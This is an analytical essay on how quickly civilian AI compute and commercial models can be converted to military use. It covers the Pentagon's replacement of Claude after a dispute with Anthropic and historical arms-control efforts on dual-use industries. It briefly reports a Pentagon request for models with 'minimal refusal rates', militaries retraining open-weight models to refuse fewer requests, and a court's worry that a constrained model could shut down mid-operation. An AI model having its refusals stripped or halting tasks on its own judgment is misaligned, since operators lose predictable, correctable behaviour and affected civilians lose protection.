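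How hard it is to connect a data centre to forces in the field depends on how much data they need to exchange. An AI agent that writes 30 tokens (pieces of words) a second produces about one kilobit a second, which even a poor radio link can carry. Live video from a drone takes a few thousand times as much. A distant data centre can send a platoon a written summary fairly easily, but it can't reliably steer the platoon's drones from their video while an enemy is jamming the signal.

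Most of these steps can go on at the same time once the legal order is in force:

*conversion time = time for the legal order + time for the longest remaining step*

Preparing for unclassified work at a headquarters would take about four months at most. Preparing for secret work at an unprepared site might take six months to a year. Both are much shorter than the 23 months that American car engine plants needed to convert to aircraft engines.

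### Chips inside weapons

Autonomous weapons need very little data-centre compute. A drone that has to find its target while the enemy jams its radio can't depend on a distant data centre, so it carries its own chip. That chip has to be small and use little power, and it runs a much smaller model than a chatbot does.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the V-BAT, a drone made by the American company Shield AI. Its computer performs 100 trillion operations a second and matches the specifications of Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a module sold for civilian robots. The paper compares this figure with an American export threshold of 4,800 and concludes that the module is 48 times too weak for the controls to cover it. The two figures are in different units, because the threshold is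 for total processing performance, which also depends on the number of bits per operation. At eight bits per operation the module scores at most 800, which is still a sixth of the threshold.

A million drones with such modules would have a total score of 800 million, the same as about 51,000 H100s, or about 0.25% of the compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Developers also need data centres to train the drones' models, but models that small take few chips to train. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected the quality of military training data to limit developers more than hardware would.

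Small chips can go into weapons about as fast as workshops can buy and install them. Russia's Lancet attack drone has used a Western-made Nvidia module to track targets. Data-centre chips can't replace these modules in a shortage, because a chip such as Nvidia's recent GB300 uses more than a kilowatt and needs liquid cooling.

A state that froze its computing capacity would therefore lose little drone capability, and a treaty that capped data centres would do almost nothing to limit drones.

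### Chip factories and Taiwan

Chip factories are the slowest to expand. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. It had to install machines that only a few suppliers make, train workers, and adjust hundreds of steps until enough of the chips worked. A factory that is already running can switch to another existing design within months, but this doesn't increase how much it can produce.

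More factories for the main processors might not produce more AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Machine tools had been a similar bottleneck for Detroit's carmakers.

Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, as 何 notes. A Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off the supply for everyone, and each side would then have to fight mostly with the chips it had already installed. Based on Epoch AI's figures for each country's share of compute, the United States would start with about seven times as much as China. If Nvidia's output fell by more than 96%, Huawei would make more new compute than Nvidia, but at Huawei's present rate, closing the gap in installed compute would take many years.

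A freeze on computing capacity is riskier than a halt to training because, if war breaks out, a state that has frozen its capacity can't buy the chips it lacks until the war ends or new factories open elsewhere.

### Reassigning a tenth of a fleet

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million GB300 chips by the end of 2025. Together they made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. If governments reassigned a tenth of each type to military work, that would be about 190,000 GB200s and 150,000 GB300s.

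Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of how many AI agents a chip can run at once. The agents work through recorded programming jobs of up to 200 turns, and the system has to keep up a minimum speed for each. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, at a minimum of 30 tokens a second. (Artificial Analysis gives the minimum as 20.) A GB200 has about two-thirds of the computing power and memory, so it might run about 38:

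*150,000 × 57.5 + 190,000 × 38 ≈ 16 million agents*

Epoch AI's estimate of how many tokens these chips can produce leads to a similar figure. If each request contains 25,000 tokens, the whole fleet can produce about 6 billion tokens a second. A tenth of the fleet could then run 17 million agents at 35 tokens a second each. If each request contains 128,000 tokens, as in long programming jobs, the same tenth could run only about 1.4 million.

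The type of chip makes an even bigger difference. Nvidia's older H200 runs 1.4 agents per chip in the same test, so 340,000 of them would run about 480,000 agents. Tuning may explain part of the gap, since Nvidia set up the GB300 system itself and Artificial Analysis set up the H200. Even so, it is hard to judge the military value of reassigned chips from their number without knowing which model they are.

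Power wouldn't be much of an obstacle. Nvidia's figures imply that each GB300 used about 0.94 kilowatts in the test. If the GB200s used as much, the reassigned chips would draw about 320 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much as its chips, so the total would be about 640 megawatts, which is less than the capacity of the New Carlisle campus alone.

People would be a much bigger limit. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, so 16 million agents would be about 12 for each of them. If every agent produced one result an hour and someone took five minutes to check it, checking would occupy:

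*16 million × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.3 million people at any moment*

That is the entire active force. An army could check only a sample of the work, or use some agents to check others. That might be good enough for sorting satellite pictures but would be reckless for choosing targets. The agents would also need secret data and permission to act on what they found. Cyber units could probably use far more agents than a planning staff could, because a program can often confirm that a break-in has worked.

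For many military purposes, then, the useful share of a country's compute may be smaller than the share it could convert. This would reduce the value of a lead in chips. If the American military could use only 2% of its country's compute, China could match that amount with about 14% of its own, although its weaker chips would probably run fewer agents. The lead would matter more for training new models, which can use as much compute as is available.

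### The civilian cost

Civilians would lose more from a wartime diversion of compute when it is already scarce. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing 3.4-fold. Hourly rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% that year.

As long as new chips keep arriving, civilian users would get the lost capacity back fairly soon:

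*months to recover = 12 × ln(1 ÷ share left to civilians) ÷ ln(yearly growth)*

The chips in the example are about 4% of the world's compute. If total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, civilian supply would recover from losing them in about two weeks. Recovery would take about six weeks if governments took a tenth of all compute, and nearly nine months if they took half. In a war that cut off Taiwan, almost no new chips would arrive, and civilian supply might not recover until the war ended.

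The harm would also depend on whose computing work the government displaced. Few people would suffer if Meta recommended posts less precisely for a year. Hospitals and engineering firms that had reorganised their work around AI could be in serious trouble within days, and some of the engineering firms might be making weapons.

### Data centres as targets

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Data centres are large and easy to find, and their transformers and cooling equipment often stand outdoors. Distance from the enemy protected Detroit's factories in the 1940s and still helps protect a data centre campus in Indiana, but it doesn't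 stop sabotage or a cyberattack on the local grid.

On Liang's figures, destroying all of the 60 or so largest data centres would leave nearly three-quarters of the world's deployed compute intact. That would be plenty for running military agents, but training a new frontier model would be much harder because it needs a great many chips working closely together.

The law of war allows attacks on some data centres. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts this definition and reads it more broadly than most countries do.

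A data centre that serves only civilians isn't a lawful target merely because someone could convert it. But the law also considers a site's "purpose", which includes its intended future use, so an enemy might argue that a data centre on a government's list for wartime conversion is already a lawful target. Preparing data centres in peacetime would save months but could therefore weaken their legal protection.

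An army that had taken over a tenth of the country's compute would also have to decide where to run its work. If it used a few chips in every data centre, no single strike would do it much damage, but an enemy could claim that all of the data centres were military objectives. If it instead used a few data centres that it shared with no one, the rest would have a better claim to protection, but the enemy would know which ones to strike.

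## How quickly commercial models become military capability

The American armed forces have needed months to start using commercial AI models, although the models changed little. Contracts, security approvals, training and links to military data took up most of the time. In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace one company's model on its classified networks with competitors' models, and this took about seven months.

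### From contract to daily use

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). The companies were to develop AI agents for national security work. The Pentagon didn't name the missions, but it had said it wanted AI for intelligence analysis and logistics, among other things.

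Contracts can themselves be an obstacle. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. Respondents found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its procurement rules, and wanted contracts they could negotiate quickly and revise as the work went on. Bowne recommends "other transactions", agreements that fall outside most of the usual rules. The 2025 awards were for prototypes, which such agreements often cover.

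A lawsuit between Anthropic and the government has produced an unusually exact history of how the military began using one model, Claude. The table combines undisputed facts from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) with dates from Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

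| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Defence and intelligence agencies begin using Claude |
| March 2025 | The Pentagon begins using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners |
| June 2025 | Officials approve Claude for sensitive but unclassified government data |
| July 2025 | Anthropic gets its own Pentagon contract |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon opens GenAI.mil, a portal for over 3 million staff and contractors, with Google's Gemini |
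| 31 August 2026 | OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok join the portal |

Anthropic also needed a top-secret clearance, which took 18 months of vetting. The contract came late because partner companies had already brought Claude into government systems. A company without such partners would probably have waited much longer for its first military user.

Even approved suppliers waited to get their models onto GenAI.mil. When the portal opened, officials said that the other companies' models would soon follow, but ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, more than a year after their makers had won their contracts. All three models on the portal are approved for sensitive unclassified data, but work on secret networks needs separate approval.

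A commercial model also has to stop refusing ordinary military requests. The court described three protections in the commercial version of Claude: training that shapes its behaviour, safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy that customers accept. On Claude Gov, the safeguards can only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The military usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In 2025, the commercial version refused some prompts from the CDC, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

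The Pentagon sought an OpenAI model with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). The Intercept, a news site, obtained the records through a lawsuit in which it had asked only for final contracts. OpenAI says the document was a draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI agreed to the clause, but its own account confirms that the Pentagon asked for it.

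Access to a model does not ensure that people use it well. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official estimated that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. This official could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to email. In July, a Pentagon team had trained sailors at Pearl Harbor to build agents, so access probably varied. Another official had begun refusing to look at staff work that nobody had run through AI, partly to make people learn to use it. A count of GenAI.mil's users would overstate how much of the models' capability the Pentagon was using.

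Effects on operations are harder to judge. A Reuters report carried by the American radio station WDEZ says that Claude supported American operations against Iran, and lists targeting weapons, planning operations and analysing information among the military's uses of AI. The armed forces clearly valued the model, but its effect on the fighting is unknown, and no public study seems to compare units with and without it.

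### Replacing Claude

The dispute that led to the replacement began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't be able to restrict lawful military operations. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), it accused Anthropic of inserting itself into the chain of command. A senior official argued in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the boundaries of the two forbidden uses were unclear and that negotiating each case would be unworkable. Amodei replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of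 use, not operational decisions. He also told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

The US government threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, then on 27 February 2026 ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Progress |
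|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | The Pentagon gets six months to stop using Claude |
| 17 March | 18 | Its AI chief expects the switch to take over a month just to begin |
| 8 June | 101 | It is testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems |
| 10 September | 195 | It has moved about 90% of classified work |
| 29 September | 214 | Its revised deadline expires |
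| 5 October | 220 | The BBC reports that it has stopped using Claude |

The March entry comes from Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) and the June entry from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, gave the 90% estimate to Vincent and other reporters. He expected to finish by the end of September. The Korean article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays the BBC's report.

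The Pentagon missed its first deadline, 27 August. 정 estimates the delay at about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude, but the BBC's report came only 39 days after that deadline. The last systems may also have missed the revised deadline of 29 September, but if so, by less than a week.

The revised deadline came from a memo that gave the armed forces 180 days from 2 April. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the Air Force issued its own order on 21 May, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July. Passing the instruction down these two levels took 98 of the 180 days. The laboratory gave contractors 54 days to remove all Anthropic products, although some had heard earlier. Many also had to find out whether they used Claude, since one company's software often relies on another's.

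Military need also slowed the move. CBS News reported that the systems affected included some for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Reuters, 2026) describes exemptions for critical operations "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the ban.

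Seven months is a fair first estimate of conversion time for a model on classified networks, but it could be too low or too high. First-time adoption should take longer, because in 2026 the Pentagon already had trained users, working data links and contracts with the replacement companies. A wartime move might be quicker, because the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it tested the alternatives and so was never without a model. A new adopter also wouldn't have to search contractors' software for hidden copies of an old model.

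Some important work moved sooner. Claude had sorted and analysed intelligence on the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the software company Palantir. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had switched the system "months ago". If that means at least two months, the switch took at most about four and a half months.

In the earlier example of two equal states, one of which starts converting three months late, a seven-month conversion gives a largest gap of 3 × 40 ÷ 7, or about 17 units. That is close to the 20 units for a six-month conversion and well above the 5 for a two-year one. Seven months is also long compared with the pace of AI progress. If METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about fourfold in 220 days, so a model that an army picks on the first day may be well behind the best model by the last. An army that can update an approved model without repeating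 the whole process avoids much of this lag.

### What a supplier can refuse

Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon but did not stop it. Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, according to Scientific American. Generals also began calling small defence AI companies, as Stone reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026).

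Anthropic had little control over what users did in the meantime. The California court found that the company's restrictions were purely contractual, and that it could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model. It could decline to sign a new contract, but it says the designation that followed has cost it billions of dollars in business.

The courts disagreed about whether the government could blacklist Anthropic. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate designation of the company under a second law. According to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it was reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might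 shut down during an operation. The California court had found that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. This makes deliberate sabotage from outside implausible, but a model's training can still lead it to refuse a task.

A company's refusal matters more when its product is hard to match. At a security conference, Michael said Anthropic would not be a Pentagon supplier but called its Mythos model, which has powerful hacking abilities, a "national security moment", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO says Anthropic won’t be DOD vendor*. The California court noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos even while defending the ban. The government would have had much less reason to do so for a model that only summarised documents.

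One company's refusal can also influence the terms other companies accept. Scientific American reports that OpenAI first gave the Pentagon the freedom it wanted, then added limits on surveillance after its chief executive came under heavy pressure, some of it from inside the company. A government can replace one supplier fairly easily but would have much more trouble if engineers at all the leading companies objected to the same use.

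The next company to refuse will probably have less power than Anthropic had. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and the department now wants several on its networks at once. With other models already approved and connected, users might be able to switch in days. A company's refusal is therefore a poor substitute for a national policy against military applications.

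### Cyber operations, analysis and planning

The seven-month figure applies to software that reads and writes for headquarters staff. Other military uses are either closer to the civilian product or much further from it. The times below are rough estimates for an army that already has an approved model.

| Field | Closest civilian work | What the army has to add | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Security testing | Legal authority, knowledge of the target | Weeks to months |
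| Planning and logistics | Office and supply work | Military data, trained users | Months |
| Intelligence analysis | Research and document review | Secret data, checks on accuracy | Months |
| Weapons design | Engineering | Laboratories, prototypes, test ranges, factories | Years |
| Autonomous weapons | Robots and driverless vehicles | Sensors, on-board models, live trials | Months for simple drones, years for complex weapons |

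Commercial models need the least conversion for cyber operations, because testing the security of a company's network and attacking it take much the same skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures those skills by having models attack simulated company networks. Newer models have generally got further than older ones.

A simulated network can still be an easier target than a real one. A military team would have to stay hidden from human defenders, perhaps for months, and learn about equipment that no simulation contains. Tests against an active defence team would help show how much those difficulties matter.

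Planning and logistics are close to office work. ChatGPT's military version is meant for documents about planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can use it for chores such as travel forms. Mistakes usually do little harm, and people can correct them. Intelligence analysis uses much the same abilities but needs secret data, so clearances and network approvals take up most of the time needed to deploy a model. Errors can also do more harm, because an analyst's summary may lead to an air strike.

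### Weapons

Even if an AI could design a missile in an afternoon, engineers would still have to build it. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that once intelligence is plentiful, laboratories, factories, test ranges and battlefield data will determine how quickly military capability advances. A new material needs measurements that no model can deduce, and a new aircraft needs tools, suppliers and skilled workers. He cites the P-51 Mustang, a fighter whose range and altitude were disappointing until pilots reported the problems and engineers gave it a different engine.

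The limit is easy to calculate. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, of which four are analysis and design and six are building, testing and setting up production. If AI speeds up only the desk work:

*new time = physical work + desk work ÷ speed-up*

If AI made the four years of design work ten times faster, the total would be 6 + 4 ÷ 10 = 6.4 years. Even if design took no time, the six years of physical work would remain. AI could shorten that work too, by choosing better experiments or replacing some tests with simulations, but engineers have to check a simulation against real measurements before they can trust it with a new design.

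Lavelle therefore wants the United States to build flexible factories and test ranges now, and to buy cheap weapons with short lives so that production lines stay busy. A state could do this while halting the training of new models, and could then put a better model to use quickly once training resumed.

Testing is a particular problem for autonomous weapons. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes a certain serious mistake less than once in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 trials in a row without that mistake. At ten live trials a day, that takes 300 days, and the result applies only to the conditions tested. If the developer then changes the model substantially, the old trials no longer establish its error rate. An army at war might accept a much higher error rate, especially for a cheap drone aimed at a trench, and so finish testing far sooner.

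Conversion also differs between two kinds of system called autonomous weapons. A language model at headquarters could pick targets from a list using the same software that analyses intelligence, so the conversion would take little technical work, even if the results were unreliable. A chatbot can do little more than help with the programming for a drone that finds its own target with a small on-board model. Anthropic's restriction could prevent Claude from being used for either, but it couldn't stop a drone company from training its own model.

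### The case against commercial foundations

Some researchers think armed forces shouldn't build on commercial models. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) focus on intelligence, surveillance and targeting, which they think policymakers neglect in favour of hypothetical biological or nuclear weapons made with AI.

Part of their objection concerns personal data. Developers train commercial models on huge amounts of it, some scraped from the web and some bought from data brokers. Information that helps a company target advertisements can also help an army identify and track people. Because the models are on sale to everyone, adversaries can exploit the same information.

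Khlaaf and colleagues also object that commercial models give an enemy new ways to attack. An outsider can sometimes recover parts of a model's training data, or train an imitation, by studying its answers, without seeing its parameters. If the military version is a modified commercial one, an enemy can practise attacks on the commercial version, which anyone can buy. They conclude that armed forces may need to keep their AI systems separate from commercial models.

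Khlaaf and colleagues argue that Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, which used AI to help select targets in Gaza, contributed to many civilian deaths through unreliable predictions. Gospel and Lavender were not general-purpose models like Claude or ChatGPT, but Khlaaf and colleagues fear that such models will repeat the pattern on a larger scale.

The Pentagon responds to the risks of commercial models by running separate government versions on restricted networks, vetting the suppliers, and using several models so that it doesn't depend on one. For many tasks, it can also have people check the results. A model trained only on data that the military controls would take much longer to build and would probably be worse at general work, so an army that insisted on one could fall behind a rival that didn't.

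Restricted networks stop outsiders from querying the military's copy, but they can't remove a weakness that entered the model during its original training. Models from different companies may share weaknesses because they learned from much of the same text. In the Anthropic case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That concession helped Anthropic, but it also supports Khlaaf and colleagues, since it means Claude's replacements carry the same kind of risk.

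Their objection is strongest for targeting, where errors kill people and an enemy has strong reason to interfere, and much weaker for travel forms. If governments accepted it only for targeting, much less of the commercial AI industry could be converted to that use, but nearly as much as before could be converted to logistics. A state would then have its own reason to hold back some military applications, whatever its rivals did.

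### What is known about China

Evidence about the Chinese military is much thinner, because it publishes no equivalent of the American court records. Most of what outsiders know comes from research papers, patents and purchasing notices, which show what people have tried or want to buy rather than what units use.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, into ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, a July 2026 article in C4ISRNet, reported that Chinese researchers had also used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train defence systems. Those companies keep the models on their own servers, so they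 can close a user's account, but only after they detect the user.

Chinese models are now good enough to make American ones less necessary. In October 2025 Reuters described military purchasing notices that mentioned DeepSeek, and a military vehicle that its state-owned maker, Norinco, said used DeepSeek's AI. Norinco had presented the vehicle in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1. If the claim is accurate, Norinco connected a new commercial model to a vehicle very quickly. But demonstrating a vehicle is far short of testing it and putting it into regular service, and Norinco had an obvious interest in associating itself with DeepSeek that month.

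Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, meaning anyone can download and run them. The Chinese military can put a copy on a closed network without asking the developer, then retrain it to refuse fewer requests. The military still has to connect the model to secret data, train its officers and test the results, and there is no good reason to assume it does these things faster than the Pentagon. But a developer that objects to how the military uses a model can't take back a copy the military has already downloaded.

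## Whether rivals can see and believe restraint

A state that holds back its AI needs to know whether its rivals are converting theirs to military use. It may also want them to see that it is holding back, since they might otherwise convert out of fear. Governments faced both problems with the aircraft and chemical industries in the 1920s and 1930s.

### Counting factories at Geneva

The League of Nations' disarmament talks dealt mainly with soldiers, ships and guns, but France wanted them to count war potential too. In 1926 the French defence council listed what it thought determined a country's power in wartime, including population, raw materials, money, geography and education (Chirouf 1988, *The French Approach to Disarmament Between 1920-1930*). The council accepted that no treaty could limit most of these. It made an exception for the aircraft and chemical industries, which a country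 could quickly convert to making weapons, and suggested an international body to watch them.

The council was thinking of Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had cut Germany's armed forces, but Germany still had more people than France and much larger steel and chemical industries. Suppose France has 100 units of standing forces and 40 of convertible industry, while Germany has 20 and 100. If both convert all their industry, France leads by 140 to 120. If France first halves its standing forces, Germany leads by 120 to 90. A treaty that counts only weapons therefore favours the country with more convertible industry.

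In May 1926 the French delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, persuaded the commission preparing the disarmament conference to consider countries' potential power to arm. *Disarmament No Nearer*, a newspaper cable, reported that Poland, Belgium, Argentina and Italy supported him. It also relayed a British correspondent's suspicion of a plot to hinder disarmament. In October, Britain and the United States were still contesting the idea, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Report* (1926).

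Chirouf also argues that soldiers and experts designed the French policy to protect France's own forces, and used war potential to press other countries for promises of help. Those motives gave other governments a reason to distrust the French argument, though they don't make it wrong. The list also suited a country that didn't want to disarm, because nobody could convert an item such as a good school system into a number of divisions.

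### Airliners

France brought a narrower proposal to the Disarmament Conference, which opened in February 1932. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) starts with the claim that arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. Any limit on air forces therefore depended on stopping countries from using their airliners in war. The French argued that without such a safeguard, each air force would have to continue growing to keep pace with civil aviation.

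The French proposed a weight limit for civil aircraft rather than asking inspectors to judge what an airliner was for. Countries could keep aircraft below the limit, but international unions would own or control all the larger transport planes and hire companies to fly them. Pilots and managers would come from many countries, and the League could requisition the fleet to use against an aggressor. The French left the limit blank and admitted in a footnote that they might have to limit engine power as well. A computing threshold for AI has the same difficulty, because one number may not capture what makes a system dangerous.

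The fear of armed airliners was reasonable. Holman (2010), in *World police for world peace*, describes a 1922 campaign by P. R. C. Groves, a retired British air officer, to subsidise airlines so that they could supply a huge bomber fleet in wartime. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, warned Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". He spoke favourably of international control of civil aviation, though without much hope.

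Philip Noel Baker, a British advocate of disarmament, thought converted airliners would be far worse in combat than specialised fighters. He expected an international force of about 1,000 fighters to be enough to protect Europe once countries had given up their air forces. In peacetime, some would be stationed at airfields across the continent, where their crews could watch for signs that airliners were being converted.

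Others objected to giving up control of an industry. Harold Balfour, a Conservative member of Parliament, said Britain could not surrender its right to develop aviation in its own way. In February 1933 the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, told the conference that his country's geography made the proposed control neither feasible nor desirable, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Regulation of Aviation* (1933). By then Britain was proposing control of civil aviation and the abolition of military aircraft.

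A year earlier Britain had ignored the French plan, as Davies (2004) shows in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*. The plan also included an international police force and stronger promises of mutual help, which Britain and the United States did not want to give. Louis Aubert, who helped draft it, privately called its central idea of common action against aggressors "unreal" except as a tactic. Britain insisted on keeping the right to bomb for "police" purposes.

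Germany left the conference for good in October 1933, and it last met in June 1934. The talks had stalled over Germany's demand for equal rights and France's demand for security, so their collapse is weak evidence about whether joint ownership of airliners could have worked. It more strongly suggests that governments will not hand over an industry they may need in a war while they doubt that anyone would help them.

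### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The United States considered international ownership again after building the atomic bomb. In 1946 a panel that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal report for the State Department. The panel concluded that inspection alone could not make a ban on atomic weapons safe. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess its owner's intentions. They would also have to police engineers who knew the plant much better than they did.

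The panel proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with radioactive tracers. This would make inspection much easier, because any national enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and would have plants of their own.

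The American government added penalties that no country could veto and took the plan to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union rejected it. The Soviets wanted the bomb banned and existing American bombs destroyed first. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 instead left civilian plants under national control and relied on inspection.

### The dead zone

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties of a technology to explain why governments accepted inspectors for nuclear plants but not for many other technologies. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell the technology's civilian uses from its military ones. When distinguishability is low, outsiders need to look more closely. The second is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, a close look reveals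 more secrets, because an inspector who comes to check one weapon also learns about many other things.

They tested the idea on 24 weapon technologies, some of which they split into periods. The table gives examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses in both sectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970: treaties with various kinds of checks | Aircraft and warships: treaties that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
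| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, spacecraft since 1970: no treaty |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell the "dead zone". Their best evidence comes from technologies that moved between cells. In 1964 the superpowers tried to freeze their missile forces, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, so the Americans demanded inspections of both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and still launched from open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

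By the late 1970s, spacecraft had become harder to distinguish from weapons, because a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American systems. Three years later the same two governments accepted intrusive inspections in a treaty on medium-range missiles, so bad relations can't fully explain their failure to agree on an anti-satellite ban.

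Vaynman and Volpe predict "insurmountable challenges" for AI arms control. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones unless inspectors can see inside them, and they think states will refuse that access because the same AI will be used in so much else. They suggest governing what states do with AI rather than what they possess, although other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

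The prediction is less secure than the history because the data leave out means of production and technologies that only improve other weapons. Those two categories cover much of AI and all chip factories. The data also list military and civilian aircraft as easy to tell apart from 1903 to 2020, although in 1932 the conference's own air commission treated armed airliners as a serious threat. If the aircraft of 1932 belong in the dead zone, the failure of the French plan fits the theory rather well. But the classification then depends on judgement, which makes the test less strict than it looks.

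### Which parts of AI an outsider can tell apart

Hickey applied the idea of distinguishability to the separate parts of AI development in 2024. The ratings below are his, with his reasons condensed.

| Part | Distinguishability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Low | Developers use much the same general data for any purpose |
| Algorithms | Very low | Developers keep them secret, and a finished model is a small file that is easy to move |
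| Compute | Low to medium | Large sites are visible, but chips have many uses |
| Software | Medium | The user's identity and aims matter more than the program |
| Hardware joined to a model | High | Military equipment is specialised, and its tests are often visible |
| Deployment | Varies | It rises if military versions become more specialised |

The data used to adapt a finished model reveal more about its purpose than the data used to train it initially. A model adapted with satellite pictures of missile launchers has a fairly obvious purpose. But adaptation is cheap and takes little data, so a state could do it late and in private. Hickey also expects military and civilian models to become harder to tell apart as they become more general, since long-term planning is as useful to a company as to an army.

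These ratings are discouraging for a ban on military applications, which fall in the dead zone. They matter less for a halt to training or a freeze on computing capacity because those limits, like the French size limit and the 1946 ban on national enrichment plants, do not depend on whether a use is civilian or military.

### What inspectors could check

A freeze on computing capacity is the easiest limit to check. Inspectors could start with the most advanced chip-printing machines, all made by the Dutch company ASML, and follow the chips from the factory to the data centre. They could then compare the number of chips with the data centre's electricity use. Satellite images can show new buildings and cooling equipment even without an agreement.

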